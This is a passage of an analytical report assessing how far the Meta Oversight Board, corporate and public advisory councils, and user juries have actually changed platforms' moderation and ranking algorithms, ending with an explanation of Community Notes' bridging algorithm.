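The clearest case of a recommendation changing a classifier began in October 2020, when an Instagram user in Brazil posted a picture to raise awareness of the signs of breast cancer. A title in Portuguese made the purpose clear, but Meta's software removed the post under the rule against nudity. The Board recommended that Meta improve its detection of text laid over images so that its systems would stop flagging posts like this.

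Meta agreed, and in July 2021 it improved the classifier that handles text on images and launched a new one to recognize health content. According to Shiffman and colleagues, Meta later told the Board that over 30 days in 2023, the improvements sent 2,500 items to human review that the system would otherwise have removed automatically, and the new classifier sent another 1,000.

The evidence for this recommendation is better than for most. Meta gave the Board a confidential account of the technical improvements, and the count of 3,500 posts sent to human review measures a change in what the system did. But reviewers may still have removed some of those posts, and Meta did not say how many stayed up.

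The count also doesn't measure what share of wrongly removed posts the changes saved. They saved up to half if Meta's software had been wrongly removing 7,000 breast cancer posts a month, but at most 1% if it had been removing 350,000. The Board asked how many such posts Meta removed in total, or at least how many in Brazil or in Portuguese, but Meta gave no figure. The Board had also suggested measuring the precision of the nudity classifier, but Meta offered the number of rerouted posts instead. Meta could not give even that number for the full two years since the launch, because its retention rules had not let it keep the older data.

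In its five-year review, the Oversight Board said it was still encouraging Meta to improve in this area and cited a later case about breast cancer posts.

### Warnings before posting

Another recommendation changed what Meta does with a classifier's score. In 2021 the Board reviewed a comment that Meta had removed as bullying, in which a supporter of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny called another user a "cowardly bot". The Board recommended that Meta promptly tell users when a single insulting word or phrase led to a removal, so that they could repost the rest.

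Meta thought that highlighting particular words could mislead people, so it built a warning instead. If its classifier is highly confident that a post breaks a rule, Meta may warn the user before the post goes up. The user can then delete the post and write a new version. The classifier can give the post the same score as before, but a high score can now lead to a warning first.

From 10 July to 1 October 2023, Meta warned users about more than 100 million items, over 17 million of them under its bullying and harassment rules. Users deleted their posts more than 20% of the time, for a total of over 20 million deletions. That is thousands of times the number of breast cancer posts that Meta sent to human review.

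However, the Board had asked how many posts survived because users reworded them, which the number of deletions doesn't show. A user who deletes a post without posting a new version loses the speech the Board wanted to protect, and if the warning was a mistake, the original post was allowed anyway. Meta's figures included no error rate for the warnings. If 80% of the warnings were correct, for instance, 20 million of the 100 million would have been unjustified. Meta could learn more by withholding warnings from a random group of users and comparing how many posts each group deleted, reworded or later had removed.

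The Board later asked for a comparable warning to help users avoid breaking the rule on hateful conduct. It was evidently unsure whether the original warning was still in effect, and added that Meta should provide a replacement if it wasn't. Meta accepted the request in full in February 2026, and its August table lists the request as complete.

### The Iranian protest slogan

In July 2022 a Facebook user posted a cartoon of Iran's supreme leader with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei". The slogan literally means "death to Khamenei", but protesters also use it to mean "down with Khamenei". In January 2023 the Board recommended that Meta tell its reviewers to allow the slogan in the context of protests in Iran, and that it reverse the penalties on users whose posts it had wrongly removed. As proof, the Board asked for the number of posts restored and accounts affected. Meta said that it had carried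 out the recommendation but gave no data, so the Board ran its own test.

The Board's data team used CrowdTangle, which covered public posts. In October 2022 a consultancy called Memetica had collected posts from the previous three months that contained the slogan. After the Board's decision, the team searched again for posts from the same three months. It assumed that Meta had restored any post that appeared in the second search but not in the first. It found 18 such posts on Instagram and 20 on Facebook.

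The team then applied a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes in each account's number of posts by size and checks whether the increases outweigh the decreases by more than chance would explain. The increases did so on Instagram (p = 0.002), where Shiffman and colleagues report nearly 30% more posts. There was no significant change on Facebook (p = 0.93). This may be partly because most of the 20 Facebook posts came from a single group, and the test counts each group as one observation, however large its gain.

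The Instagram result depends heavily on which accounts Shiffman and colleagues included. They left out ten accounts, with ten posts between them, that appeared only in the first search, because they could not tell why the accounts had disappeared. That is understandable, but it discards decreases while keeping increases. The number of posts rose from 94 to 102 (9%) with those accounts included, and from 84 to 102 (21%) without them. Neither matches the reported figure of nearly 30%, and they don't show how they calculated it.

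Posts could also have reappeared for other reasons, such as a user making an account public again. The team had no comparison group, such as posts with a similar slogan that the recommendation did not cover, and it could not see private accounts. Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confidently attribute the increase to restored posts. The test is some evidence that Meta restored posts, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many. In its five-year review, the Oversight Board nevertheless wrote that Meta's change of position "led to a 29% increase" on Instagram, and did not mention the result for Facebook.

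A later figure from the data team has a similar weakness. Meta used to remove many posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it classes as dangerous. After Meta relaxed this rule on the Board's advice, the team compared March to August 2024 with October 2024 to April 2025 and found a 19.5% increase in daily posts that contained the word and had more than 50,000 views. But Israel killed the leaders of Hezbollah and Hamas in September and October 2024, and their deaths would have led many people to use the word regardless of Meta's rules.

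### Emoji training data and the review queue

In 2026, Meta answered two recommendations for changes to the internal workings of its enforcement systems. One followed the Oversight Board's *Emojis Targeting Black People* (2026), a decision on two posts from May 2025 that used monkey emojis as racist insults. One post was a Brazilian video about football clubs, and the other was a comment under a video that condemned racism in Ireland. Meta's classifiers detected both posts but took no action, because they classified the Brazilian video as within the rules and could not confidently identify the Irish comment as English. Seventy-four people reported the posts, and human reviewers left both up on appeal.

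In this case, the Board asked Meta to audit its training data and keep it up to date with emoji examples. The Board would accept the detailed results of the first audit, with a list of planned improvements, as proof. Meta labelled its answer as full implementation, but the commitment in its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025), which the company updated in April 2026, is much weaker. Meta wrote that its data already included hateful emojis across languages and that it generally updated the data every day. It said it would consider how to share insights with the Board in confidence, but it gave no date for an audit and did not clearly promise one. In August the recommendation was still in progress.

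Daily updates do not replace an audit. Meta trains these classifiers on human reviewers' decisions about posts, and in both cases the reviewers were wrong. If those two decisions went into the training data, they trained the model to classify the posts as acceptable, and more data from the same reviewers could reinforce the mistake. An audit could find and correct such examples.

Meta also said that it monitors the precision of its classifiers. But precision would not reveal posts like these, which the system let through, whereas recall would. The large language models Meta added as a second opinion have the same limitation, because they concentrate on content that other systems have already flagged for removal.

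The Board's choice to investigate this case did lead to one repair without a recommendation. A fault in Meta's tools had sent the Brazilian video to a reviewer who didn't know Portuguese, and Meta told the Board that it had fixed the fault.

The other recommendation is to send page takedowns to in-house reviewers first. It concerns the algorithm that ranks the queue for General Secondary Review, a second look at some enforcement decisions. Meta agreed to it in part, and the work was still in progress in August. Under Meta's definition of "in part", it could finish this work without changing the ranking. The share of page takedowns that in-house staff checked before and after the change would be better evidence. It would also help to know which other decisions had to wait longer, since the staff can review only a limited number.

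Vaguer recommendations are easier for a company to mark as complete. In May 2026 Meta partly accepted the recommendation to invest in stronger tools for detecting AI-generated content. Meta's table listed it as in progress in June and complete by August, but doesn't describe what Meta had built or how much better it worked. In *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*, the Oversight Board welcomed Meta's work on detection and labelling but called for a faster and broader response.

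### The Board's account and its critics

The Oversight Board concluded after five years that its work had made Meta "more accountable, more transparent and better-informed". Turner, who wrote Meta's report on the second half of 2025, similarly describes the Board as a model for governing content at scale. She also reports that Meta made its notices to affected users more specific after the Board pressed it to be more open about government requests. Over a year, notification rates rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram.

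In AFP's *Facebook's 'supreme court' reflects on five years of mixed results*, Jan Penfrat of European Digital Rights, a campaign group in Brussels, said that content moderation on Meta's platforms had got worse since the Oversight Board began. He thought effective oversight would need to be much bigger and faster, with the power to change how the platforms work.

Both accounts could be right. The Board is counting changes it asked for, while Penfrat is judging the whole system, including decisions Meta made without the Board, such as the policy overhaul of January 2025. But he gave AFP no measurements, and a general decline would not prove that the recommendations had failed, because moderation might have got even worse without them.

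Some of the documented improvements appear small next to Meta's error figures. According to Meta, people post hundreds of billions of items on Facebook and Instagram each quarter, and the company wrongly removes less than 0.1% of them. That percentage is low because it is a share of everything posted, including material Meta never considered removing, but it would still allow up to 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts. The true number may be far lower, but the changes for breast cancer posts kept only about 10,500 items a quarter from automatic removal. In late 2025, a single bug briefly more than doubled mistaken removals.

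The Board admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like. It also argues that a refused recommendation can still do some good, because publicity about a problem may help campaigners or lead Meta to fix it later. This is plausible, but neither the Board's tallies nor Meta's would capture such effects, because both organizations record a refusal as final.

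## Advisory councils without binding powers

An advisory council can see a product while engineers are still designing it, when it is easy to change, whereas Meta's Oversight Board usually sees a system after it has made a mistake. But the council is weaker in most other ways. The company or agency appoints its members, decides what to show them and usually doesn't have to answer them publicly, while Meta has to reply to the Board's recommendations.

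Before a launch, a council can warn managers about a risk they missed or support employees who already had doubts. If it may publish its advice, customers, journalists and legislators can ask why the company ignored it. Members can also resign, which deprives the company of the credibility it hoped to gain from them. But each member can resign only once, and afterwards no longer sees what the company is planning.

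The effects of a council's advice are especially hard to prove because a successful council often prevents something, leaving outsiders no new setting or feature to inspect.

### Axon and face recognition

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for police, set up a board of outside experts in 2018 to advise on its AI products. The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes the arrangement in unusual detail. The 11 members came from fields such as computer science, privacy, civil liberties and policing. Each could receive $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two annual meetings. The board's role did not include approving products, but Axon agreed to consult it early, and the chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly attended its meetings.

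The board wrote that Axon had never failed to provide information the board requested. In return, members signed non-disclosure agreements covering products in development. They could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but not one that Axon dropped. The public therefore cannot see some of the best possible evidence of the board's influence. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited declined to join, and the agreements were one reason.

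The board spent more time on face recognition than on any other technology. Axon distinguished face detection, which finds a face in an image, from re-identification, which follows the same face through a video, and from face matching, which compares a face with a database to identify the person. Axon was developing detection and re-identification, mainly so that police could obscure faces in footage before releasing it. The board supported that work and concentrated on matching.

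Members questioned Axon's engineers about what body cameras could do, then worked through three hypothetical uses with the staff: identifying a driver who had forgotten her license, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and spotting people on a local "most wanted" list. The board preferred to discuss false positives (wrong matches) and false negatives (missed matches) separately instead of quoting a single accuracy figure. A stricter setting reduces one kind of error but increases the other, as in content moderation. The board thought a search for missing people could justify more false alerts than a search for suspects, because a false alert about a suspect might lead an officer to treat an innocent person as dangerous.

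In June 2019, the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough to justify its use on body cameras. The technology performed poorly under real conditions and made more errors with women, young people and people of color. The board asked Axon to commit not to develop face matching products. Smith said the same day, in a statement that Complex quoted, that Axon would not be commercializing face matching on its body cameras "at this time".

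There is some direct evidence that the board influenced this decision. In an interview that June, Smith said that without the board Axon might have moved ahead before it understood what could go wrong. But he had created the board, so he had an interest in showing that it worked. Axon had also told the board that none of its staff were working on putting face matching into a product, so the pledge required little of Axon at the time and changed no deployed algorithm. Most likely, the board turned the absence of a plan into a public commitment, which made it more awkward for Axon to change course later.

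### The armed drones and the resignations

The board's influence on Axon's later plans was more mixed. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members credited the board with several changes, including Axon's withdrawal of a new software tool that collected data from social media sites. Withdrawing a tool is stronger evidence of influence than promising not to build one, but the members gave no further details about the tool and did not explain how Axon reached its decision. They also acknowledged that Axon had rejected some of their earlier advice.

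In spring 2022, Axon consulted the board about a small pilot of a drone that carried a Taser. Police would use the drone only where it might save them from having to fire a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot. Members knew Axon might proceed anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began work on a public report.

Before members of its ethics board could finish their work, Axon announced a much bigger project. On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the company said it wanted to station armed drones and live-streaming cameras in schools and other public places. Board members had pleaded with the company to hold back. Nine of them resigned on 6 June, and Axon stopped work on the drone, as MPR News reported in *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

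Smith said he had wanted to start a public discussion. Barry Friedman, a law professor who resigned from the board, replied that this was "really just jumping over the head of the board", according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. Smith called it unfortunate that the members left before Axon could address their technical questions.

The sequence of events suggests that the board's private advice had failed, because Axon knew about the 8–4 vote when it announced a more ambitious plan and stopped only after the dispute became public. The effect of the resignations is harder to separate from that of the wider outcry. The digital rights group EFF (2022), one of whose staff had served on the board in a personal capacity, thanked both the board members and the people who had complained on social media.

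Axon described its decision as a pause, according to Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). It later bought a company that made military drones, as Reilly reported in *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*. Axon was evidently still interested in drones, though the purchase doesn't prove that it had revived the plan for schools.

### Face recognition returns in Edmonton

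In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with face recognition. As many as 50 officers wore them, according to The Record's *Canadian police department becomes first to trial body cameras*. The cameras were meant to alert officers to suspects wanted for serious crimes, and the police had flagged or issued a "caution" about 6,341 people. This resembles the "most wanted" list that the ethics board had discussed in 2019.

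Smith called the trial "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. That may fit the wording of his 2019 pledge, which covered commercial products and applied only "at this time". Axon had also kept researching face recognition after the pledge, according to EFF.

It is less clear that the trial followed the board's advice. The board had left open the possibility that face recognition could become acceptable if it grew far more accurate and worked equally well across groups, so better technology could justify revisiting the question. But the board had also asked for evidence of benefits and an open, democratic decision before any police force adopted the technology. Friedman told the Associated Press that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate, testing or expert vetting. Biometric Update reported that Edmonton's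 police had not obtained approval from Alberta's privacy commissioner. Kate Robertson, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, called the trial probably the riskiest algorithmic surveillance program she had seen in Canada, according to Citizen Lab's *Edmonton Police Trial AI Facial Recognition Bodycams* (2026).

Critics could still judge the trial against the 2019 advice. But Friedman no longer attended Axon's meetings, so he learned less about the company's plans and had to object from outside.

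### YouTube's limits on repeated recommendations

Axon's board dealt mainly with proposed products. YouTube's Youth and Families Advisory Committee, a group of outside specialists in areas such as child development, contributed to a change in a ranking system already in use.

In November 2023, YouTube announced that it would limit how often it recommended certain kinds of video to teenagers in the United States. It later extended the limits to other countries. YouTube said its advisory committee had helped it identify videos that might be harmless on their own but could harm some teenagers who watched many of them. These included videos that idealized particular body weights, fitness levels or physical features, and videos that showed intimidation or fights without physical contact.

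Removing individual videos would not address this problem, because each one may comply with YouTube's rules. The system has to identify videos that belong to the same category and limit how many it recommends to the same person. In its announcement, YouTube didn't specify that limit or report how many such videos teenagers saw before and after the change.

YouTube describes the committee's contribution fairly specifically, but the company was also under legal pressure. School districts had sued it over harm to students, and nine days before the announcement, dozens of American states sued Meta over similar concerns. YouTube had probably been working on the limits for longer than that, so the states' lawsuits are unlikely to have started the project. But the broader legal threat may have made the company more willing to listen to its committee.

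An outside test later cast doubt on how well YouTube protected teenagers. In December 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *YouTube's Anorexia Algorithm*. Its researchers simulated a 13-year-old American girl who had watched a video about eating disorders, and recorded 1,000 of the resulting recommendations. They judged that about a third of the videos contained harmful material about eating disorders. Nearly two-thirds concerned eating disorders or weight loss more generally.

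These results are hard to reconcile with an effective limit on repetition, but they don't show that the limit had no effect, because the group had no comparable figures from before November 2023 and no matching adult accounts. The simulated girl also started with a video on eating disorders, so the test is weak evidence of what teenagers see by default. Some of the videos may have broken YouTube's rules, in which case the problem was partly a failure of moderation, which the committee's categories did not address.

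### Councils that ended early

Google's external council on AI ended before it could advise on anything. The company announced the eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings that year, on subjects such as face recognition and fairness in machine learning. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, soon said he would not serve. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, saying it could not work as intended in the current environment.

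Google's employees changed the company's decision in nine days, before the council had met. They had no formal power over the appointments either, but Google depended on their work and could easily do without the council. James's critics thought her views disqualified her from advising on systems that could discriminate. Others saw an advantage in including conservatives on a body meant to represent society, and Google had not settled this question before it announced the names.

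Twitter set up its Trust and Safety Council in 2016, and by 2022 the council included about 100 outside groups and experts on subjects such as child safety, suicide prevention and human rights. It advised on rules and product changes, but Twitter decided when to consult it. Wired reported in 2019 that members had complained in a letter about how little contact the company had with them.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he promised that a new content moderation council would meet before the company made major decisions or restored banned accounts. In November, he restored Donald Trump's account after polling users, without any such council. Three members of Twitter's existing advisory council resigned on 8 December, saying that users' safety was declining. Four days later, Twitter dissolved the council by email, less than an hour before members expected to meet with the company.

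The resignations at Twitter came with public warnings, as they had at Axon, but produced no comparable concession, probably because Twitter's new owner had little use for the council's endorsement. Axon sold to public agencies and had spent four years presenting its board as a sign of responsibility, so the resignations there threatened an endorsement it valued.

### A police ethics committee

Public agencies also use advisory bodies to review their algorithms. In 2019, England's West Midlands Police and the elected commissioner who oversees the force set up an ethics committee to examine its data projects. The committee could advise against a tool but could not forbid it. Unlike most corporate councils, it published its minutes and many of the papers it received.

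One of the committee's first cases was a model that scored known offenders on how likely they were to commit more serious crimes. Members asked how police would use the scores, whether biased records would distort them, and what benefit the force expected. The Guardian reported their concerns in April 2019, so the questions were public while the police were still developing the model. The questions alone don't show that the police changed it.

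The outcome was clearer for the National Data Analytics Solution, a project led by the force and funded by the Home Office. The project was building a model to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. Its developers initially reported precision of up to 75%, then found a coding error in the training data. According to Wired's August 2020 account, which drew on the committee's published papers, the corrected precision for the West Midlands was 14% to 19%. More than 80 of every 100 people the model flagged would not have gone on to commit such an offence.

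The committee unanimously rejected the proposal to take the model further, and the developers stopped work on it in that form. The rejection may have mattered, because managers who had already spent money on the model might otherwise have looked for a use for it. But the developers found the error themselves, and it removed most of the case for the project. The committee's more certain contribution was publishing its papers. Without them, the public might never have learned how much the first figures overstated the model's performance.

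### Amsterdam's welfare model

In Amsterdam, an advisory body opposed an algorithm that the city later abandoned, but much happened between the objection and that decision. The city spent three years developing Smart Check, a model that helped staff decide which welfare applications needed further investigation. It used 15 pieces of data about each applicant, according to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. The city hoped the model would be less biased and more effective than its existing process.

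During development, officials consulted the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups who advised the city on welfare, and the council opposed the project. Its members had experience of the welfare system that the engineers lacked. They questioned not just the model's error rates but whether the city should use an algorithm to cast suspicion on people asking for help. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, describes changes the city made before it tested the model on real applications between April and August 2023. The council may have improved the design, but it did not stop the test.

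The trial then gave the city new reasons to stop. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an MIT Technology Review investigation republished by the Pulitzer Center, reports that an early version of the model wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. Engineers narrowed the gap by reweighting the training data, but on live applications the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

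Amsterdam ended the project in November 2023. The city had gone ahead despite the Participation Council's objection and gave up only after it had the trial's results, which suggests that the results mattered more. However, in its own account the city called the trial positive and said the elected city council had played a role in ending the project. If it did, politics may also have mattered, and the Participation Council's criticism could have influenced elected members without changing the officials' minds.

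The public record is not enough to measure that indirect influence. It would have helped to have a document from before the trial in which the city stated how much bias it would tolerate and what it would do if the model exceeded that limit. Results over the limit could explain the decision on their own, whereas if the results had stayed within it, the objections of the Participation Council and the politicians would look more important.

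Soon after the project ended, Amsterdam's elected council abolished the Participation Council by repealing the ordinance that had established it. The city's published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) followed a proposal dated 12 December 2023. The Participation Council's work covered much more than Smart Check, so the timing is poor evidence of retaliation. But the citizens who had questioned the model would no longer have that role if the city tried again.

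### OpenAI's adult mode

OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. The members included psychologists and specialists in child development and digital health. The announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), said that the council would only advise and that OpenAI would remain responsible for its decisions. Some members had already advised informally on parental controls for ChatGPT, and OpenAI said that their feedback had shaped which controls it built first and the tone of its messages to families. In February 2026, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) described work with the council's experts on a feature that would let adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify when the user might need support.

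OpenAI wanted to make these changes anyway, and the experts helped with the details. The planned adult mode, which would let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, was a harder test of the council's influence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced it within hours of the council's introduction. When critics objected, he replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025).

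The council learned more about the plan in January 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, council members unanimously opposed the plan. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways around the age checks. One member, referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI told the council it intended to go ahead anyway.

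The age checks were a serious problem because OpenAI's age-estimation system had at times classified about 12% of minors as adults. With around 100 million underage users a week, that error rate would let about 12 million of them past the checks. OpenAI said its error rate was in line with the industry's, but a typical rate can still be unacceptable for this purpose at that scale.

In early March, OpenAI postponed adult mode, saying it had more important products to work on but still planned to release the feature. Later that month, it shelved the feature indefinitely. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it first wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported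 that the feature still had no launch date.

OpenAI's stated reason closely matches the council's warning about dependency, which is some evidence of influence. But the company had several other reasons to stop:

- Engineers had trouble training models to produce erotic text without also producing illegal scenarios.
- Employees objected, and one senior employee left over the issue, according to Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*.
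- Some investors thought that the feature would endanger OpenAI's reputation for little profit. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* reported that their criticism and the resistance inside the company had been decisive.

The council's advice alone did not change OpenAI's plan in January. It may have had more influence in March, after the Wall Street Journal had made it public and the other problems had accumulated. Outsiders cannot tell how much the council's advice and the investors' views each contributed, because the accounts of the meeting and of those views both rely largely on unnamed people. OpenAI also held back a new feature, so its decision did not change the existing chatbot or the emotional attachment that some users already had to it.

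### When advice seems to work

Early consultation helps, but it is not enough on its own. Axon's board, Amsterdam's Participation Council and OpenAI's experts all objected before a launch, yet Axon initially went ahead with drones, Amsterdam with its welfare algorithm and OpenAI with adult mode. Axon decided differently on face recognition because it had no product to give up and its chief executive had not publicly promised one. By contrast, Smith had promoted Taser drones for years and Altman had already announced adult mode. A council that hears of a plan before engineers start building may still be too late if the chief executive has publicly committed to it. Early consultation is not strictly necessary either, since YouTube adjusted a recommendation system that had been running for years.

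Publication has a similarly uneven record. Axon's board and the West Midlands committee published their reasoning, which let outsiders compare the advice with what happened next. YouTube's committee apparently influenced a live system without issuing a report. Axon made its drone announcement before its board could publish, so a right to publish is more useful if the host organization must also wait for the report.

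A threat to resign is credible only if the company would lose something by it. The nine resignations at Axon probably helped to stop the drone project, but those at Twitter did not keep the company from dissolving its council. Members who resign also give up future influence for one attempt to stop a particular plan. That was arguably worthwhile at Axon, where the board's advice had just failed, but it would make little sense over a minor disagreement.

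In most cases where a council's advice prevailed, there were other reasons to follow it. Face matching was unreliable, the drone caused a public outcry, the police model had a coding error, Amsterdam's model failed its own trial, and OpenAI faced objections from investors and staff. These other reasons make it easy to underrate the councils, because good advice often identifies a problem that others will discover too. But the cases provide little evidence that a council can stop a profitable product that works as intended. A body with the power to block a release is better suited to that task.

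Companies could make the influence of their councils much easier to judge. Before consulting a council, a company could write down what it planned to do, when, and what would change its mind. It could then publish that record with the council's advice and the company's final decision, leaving out real trade secrets. The record would show whether there had been a plan to change, though it would not separate the effect of the advice from that of other events in the meantime.

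## User juries and public panels

Companies use the judgements of ordinary users in three main ways. They can train a model on these judgements, let users' ratings control part of a live system, or ask a panel how a model should behave and write some of the panel's answers into the model's rules. Members of an advisory council have to persuade a manager, but a juror's vote can affect a system without any manager looking at it. Managers still decide beforehand what the vote will do.

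### Verdicts as training data

Online games adopted juries early because they have millions of players and a lot of misconduct. In 2011 Riot Games, the maker of League of Legends, opened the Tribunal, where players read chat logs and voted to punish or pardon other players reported for abuse. Riot closed it in 2014 and moved to automated penalties. Jeffrey Lin, who led this work at Riot, wrote in Recode in 2015 that players had cast more than 100 million votes, which gave the company a foundation for its machine learning. He also wrote that verbal abuse had fallen by more than 40%. But Riot had changed several things in those years, so the drop can't be credited to the jurors alone.

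In an independent test of how well a model could learn from the Tribunal, Jeremy Blackburn and Haewoon Kwak trained a classifier on 1.46 million cases (*STFU NOOB!*, 2014). It predicted verdicts well when the jurors had been nearly unanimous, but less well when they were divided. Such a model can therefore handle many of the easy cases, but those for which people most want a jury remain difficult.

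There is more detail about Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a shooting game made by Valve. Its jury system was called Overwatch (unrelated to the game of that name). John McDonald, a Valve programmer, explained in a 2018 talk how the company used the verdicts to train a cheat detector called VACnet. Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive*, by a company that sells hosting for games, summarizes the talk, and MTV's *'Counter-Strike* lists how Valve chose its jurors. The process worked as follows:

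1. Players reported a suspected cheater, and Valve prepared an anonymous replay of eight rounds.
2. Valve showed the replay to experienced players. It selected them by their wins, skill, hours played, age of account and low number of reports against them.
3. The jurors voted, and a statistical model combined their votes. Valve required about 99.8% confidence for a conviction, which led to a ban.
4. Engineers turned the replays into data about each shot, such as the weapon, the result and how the player's aim moved from half a second before the shot to a quarter of a second after. They trained VACnet to take 140 consecutive shots and predict how likely a jury was to convict.
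5. VACnet examined new matches and sent the most suspicious players to the jurors, alongside the cases that players reported.
6. The new verdicts became training data for the next version. Retraining took about six hours.

Jurors convicted in 15–30% of the cases that players submitted, but in 80–95% of those from Valve's VACnet, according to PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters*. After Valve introduced VACnet to a two-against-two mode, the conviction rate there was 99% until cheaters adapted.

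These rates measure precision, with the jurors' verdict as the standard, but not recall, because nobody knows how many cheaters VACnet missed. Valve had designed it to catch aimbots, programs that aim for the player, because shots are easy to locate in the data. McDonald said subtle cheats remained difficult. If VACnet had been the only source of cases, it might never have learned about the kinds of cheating it overlooked. Valve avoided this by continuing to take cases from players' reports, so jurors could recognize a new cheat first and VACnet could learn it from their verdicts.

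McDonald also said that players were encountering fewer cheaters and complaining much less. That may be true, but VACnet was not the only possible cause. In 2016 Valve had introduced Trust Score, which predicts how likely someone is to be banned and matches players with similar scores. Honest players would then meet fewer cheaters even if the number of cheaters stayed the same. The conviction rates are better evidence, and they show that the jurors' verdicts produced a detector that chose cases far better than players did.

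Valve has since changed what a verdict does. It switched Overwatch off around the time it announced Counter-Strike 2 and restored it in April 2024, according to GGRecon's *What does Overwatch mean in CS2?*. In August 2026 it gave a limited number of players a new version in which verdicts help train VACnet but no longer directly affect the suspect (Ponikarchyk, 2026, *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*). By then VACnet could cancel a match as soon as it detected a cheater. Jurors in this version no longer decide individual cases, but they may have more influence over the detector's future behavior than jurors whose verdicts only settle the case at hand.

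Some large juries only settle cases. Since 2012, volunteers on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site, have voted on disputes between buyers and sellers. *Taobao, Federalism, and the Emergence of Law, Chinese Style* (2018), by Lizhi Liu and Barry Weingast, is about how a platform's private legal system can make up for weak courts, so it is better evidence about settling disputes than about changing algorithms.

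### Simulated juries

Valve could treat its jurors as interchangeable because a player either cheated or didn't. People disagree much more about whether a comment is toxic, and the answer may depend on who the comment is about. Developers usually combine several annotators' labels into one, which lets the majority overrule the people a comment insults.

Mitchell Gordon, Michelle Lam and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Jury Learning* (2022). Their model predicts how each annotator would rate a comment, based on the text, the annotator's earlier ratings and some personal characteristics. A developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example that half of its 12 members should be women. The software draws suitable annotators from the dataset, predicts their votes and combines them. It repeats this with many juries so that the result doesn't depend on a single draw.

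When Gordon and colleagues asked people who moderate online communities to specify juries, the moderators' choices changed 14% of the classifications. That is a substantial effect from a decision that developers often make without noticing. However, the system only predicts how jurors would judge a new comment, and no real juror sees it. The predictions may be wrong, especially for groups with few annotators in the data, and real jurors might change their minds after hearing from each other. The 14% was also measured in a research system, not on a live platform.

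### How Community Notes chooses a note

Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteer users write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate whether the notes are helpful. A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, and no employee has to approve it.

The software, known as a bridging algorithm, tries to predict each rating with this equation:

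predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The rater term accounts for some people rating more generously than others. The viewpoint factors capture support that comes from a shared outlook. The note term is the remaining support, and the software publishes the note if this term meets the threshold of 0.4.

Suppose "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, the overall mean is 0.5, and all raters are equally generous. From earlier ratings, the software has given people in group A a viewpoint factor of −1 and people in group B a factor of +1. They now rate three notes:

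| Note (invented ratings) | Group A | Group B | Note's viewpoint factor | Note term | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All say helpful | All say not helpful | −0.5 | 0 | No |
| Second | All say helpful | All say helpful | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Third | All say helpful | Nobody rates it | About −0.42 | About 0.08 | No |

For the first note, the equation predicts 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for group A and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for group B. Viewpoint explains every rating, so the note term is zero. A thousand more supporters from group A would barely change this, because the equation already predicts that they will like the note. Viewpoint can't explain why both groups liked the second note, so the note term must account for those ratings.

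The third note is ambiguous, since it could be good or merely partisan. When the software fits the equation, it penalizes large values, and X's published settings penalize the note term five times as heavily as the viewpoint factor. The software therefore attributes five-sixths of the support to viewpoint and only one-sixth to the note. (The real system also requires a minimum number of ratings and uses several variants of the equation.)

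The equation doesn't check whether a note is true. The software finds whatever division best explains past ratings, without using data on anyone's politics. That division might be between left and right, but it could also be between fans and critics of a football star, an example an expert gave Meta's Oversight Board.

### How many notes appear, and when

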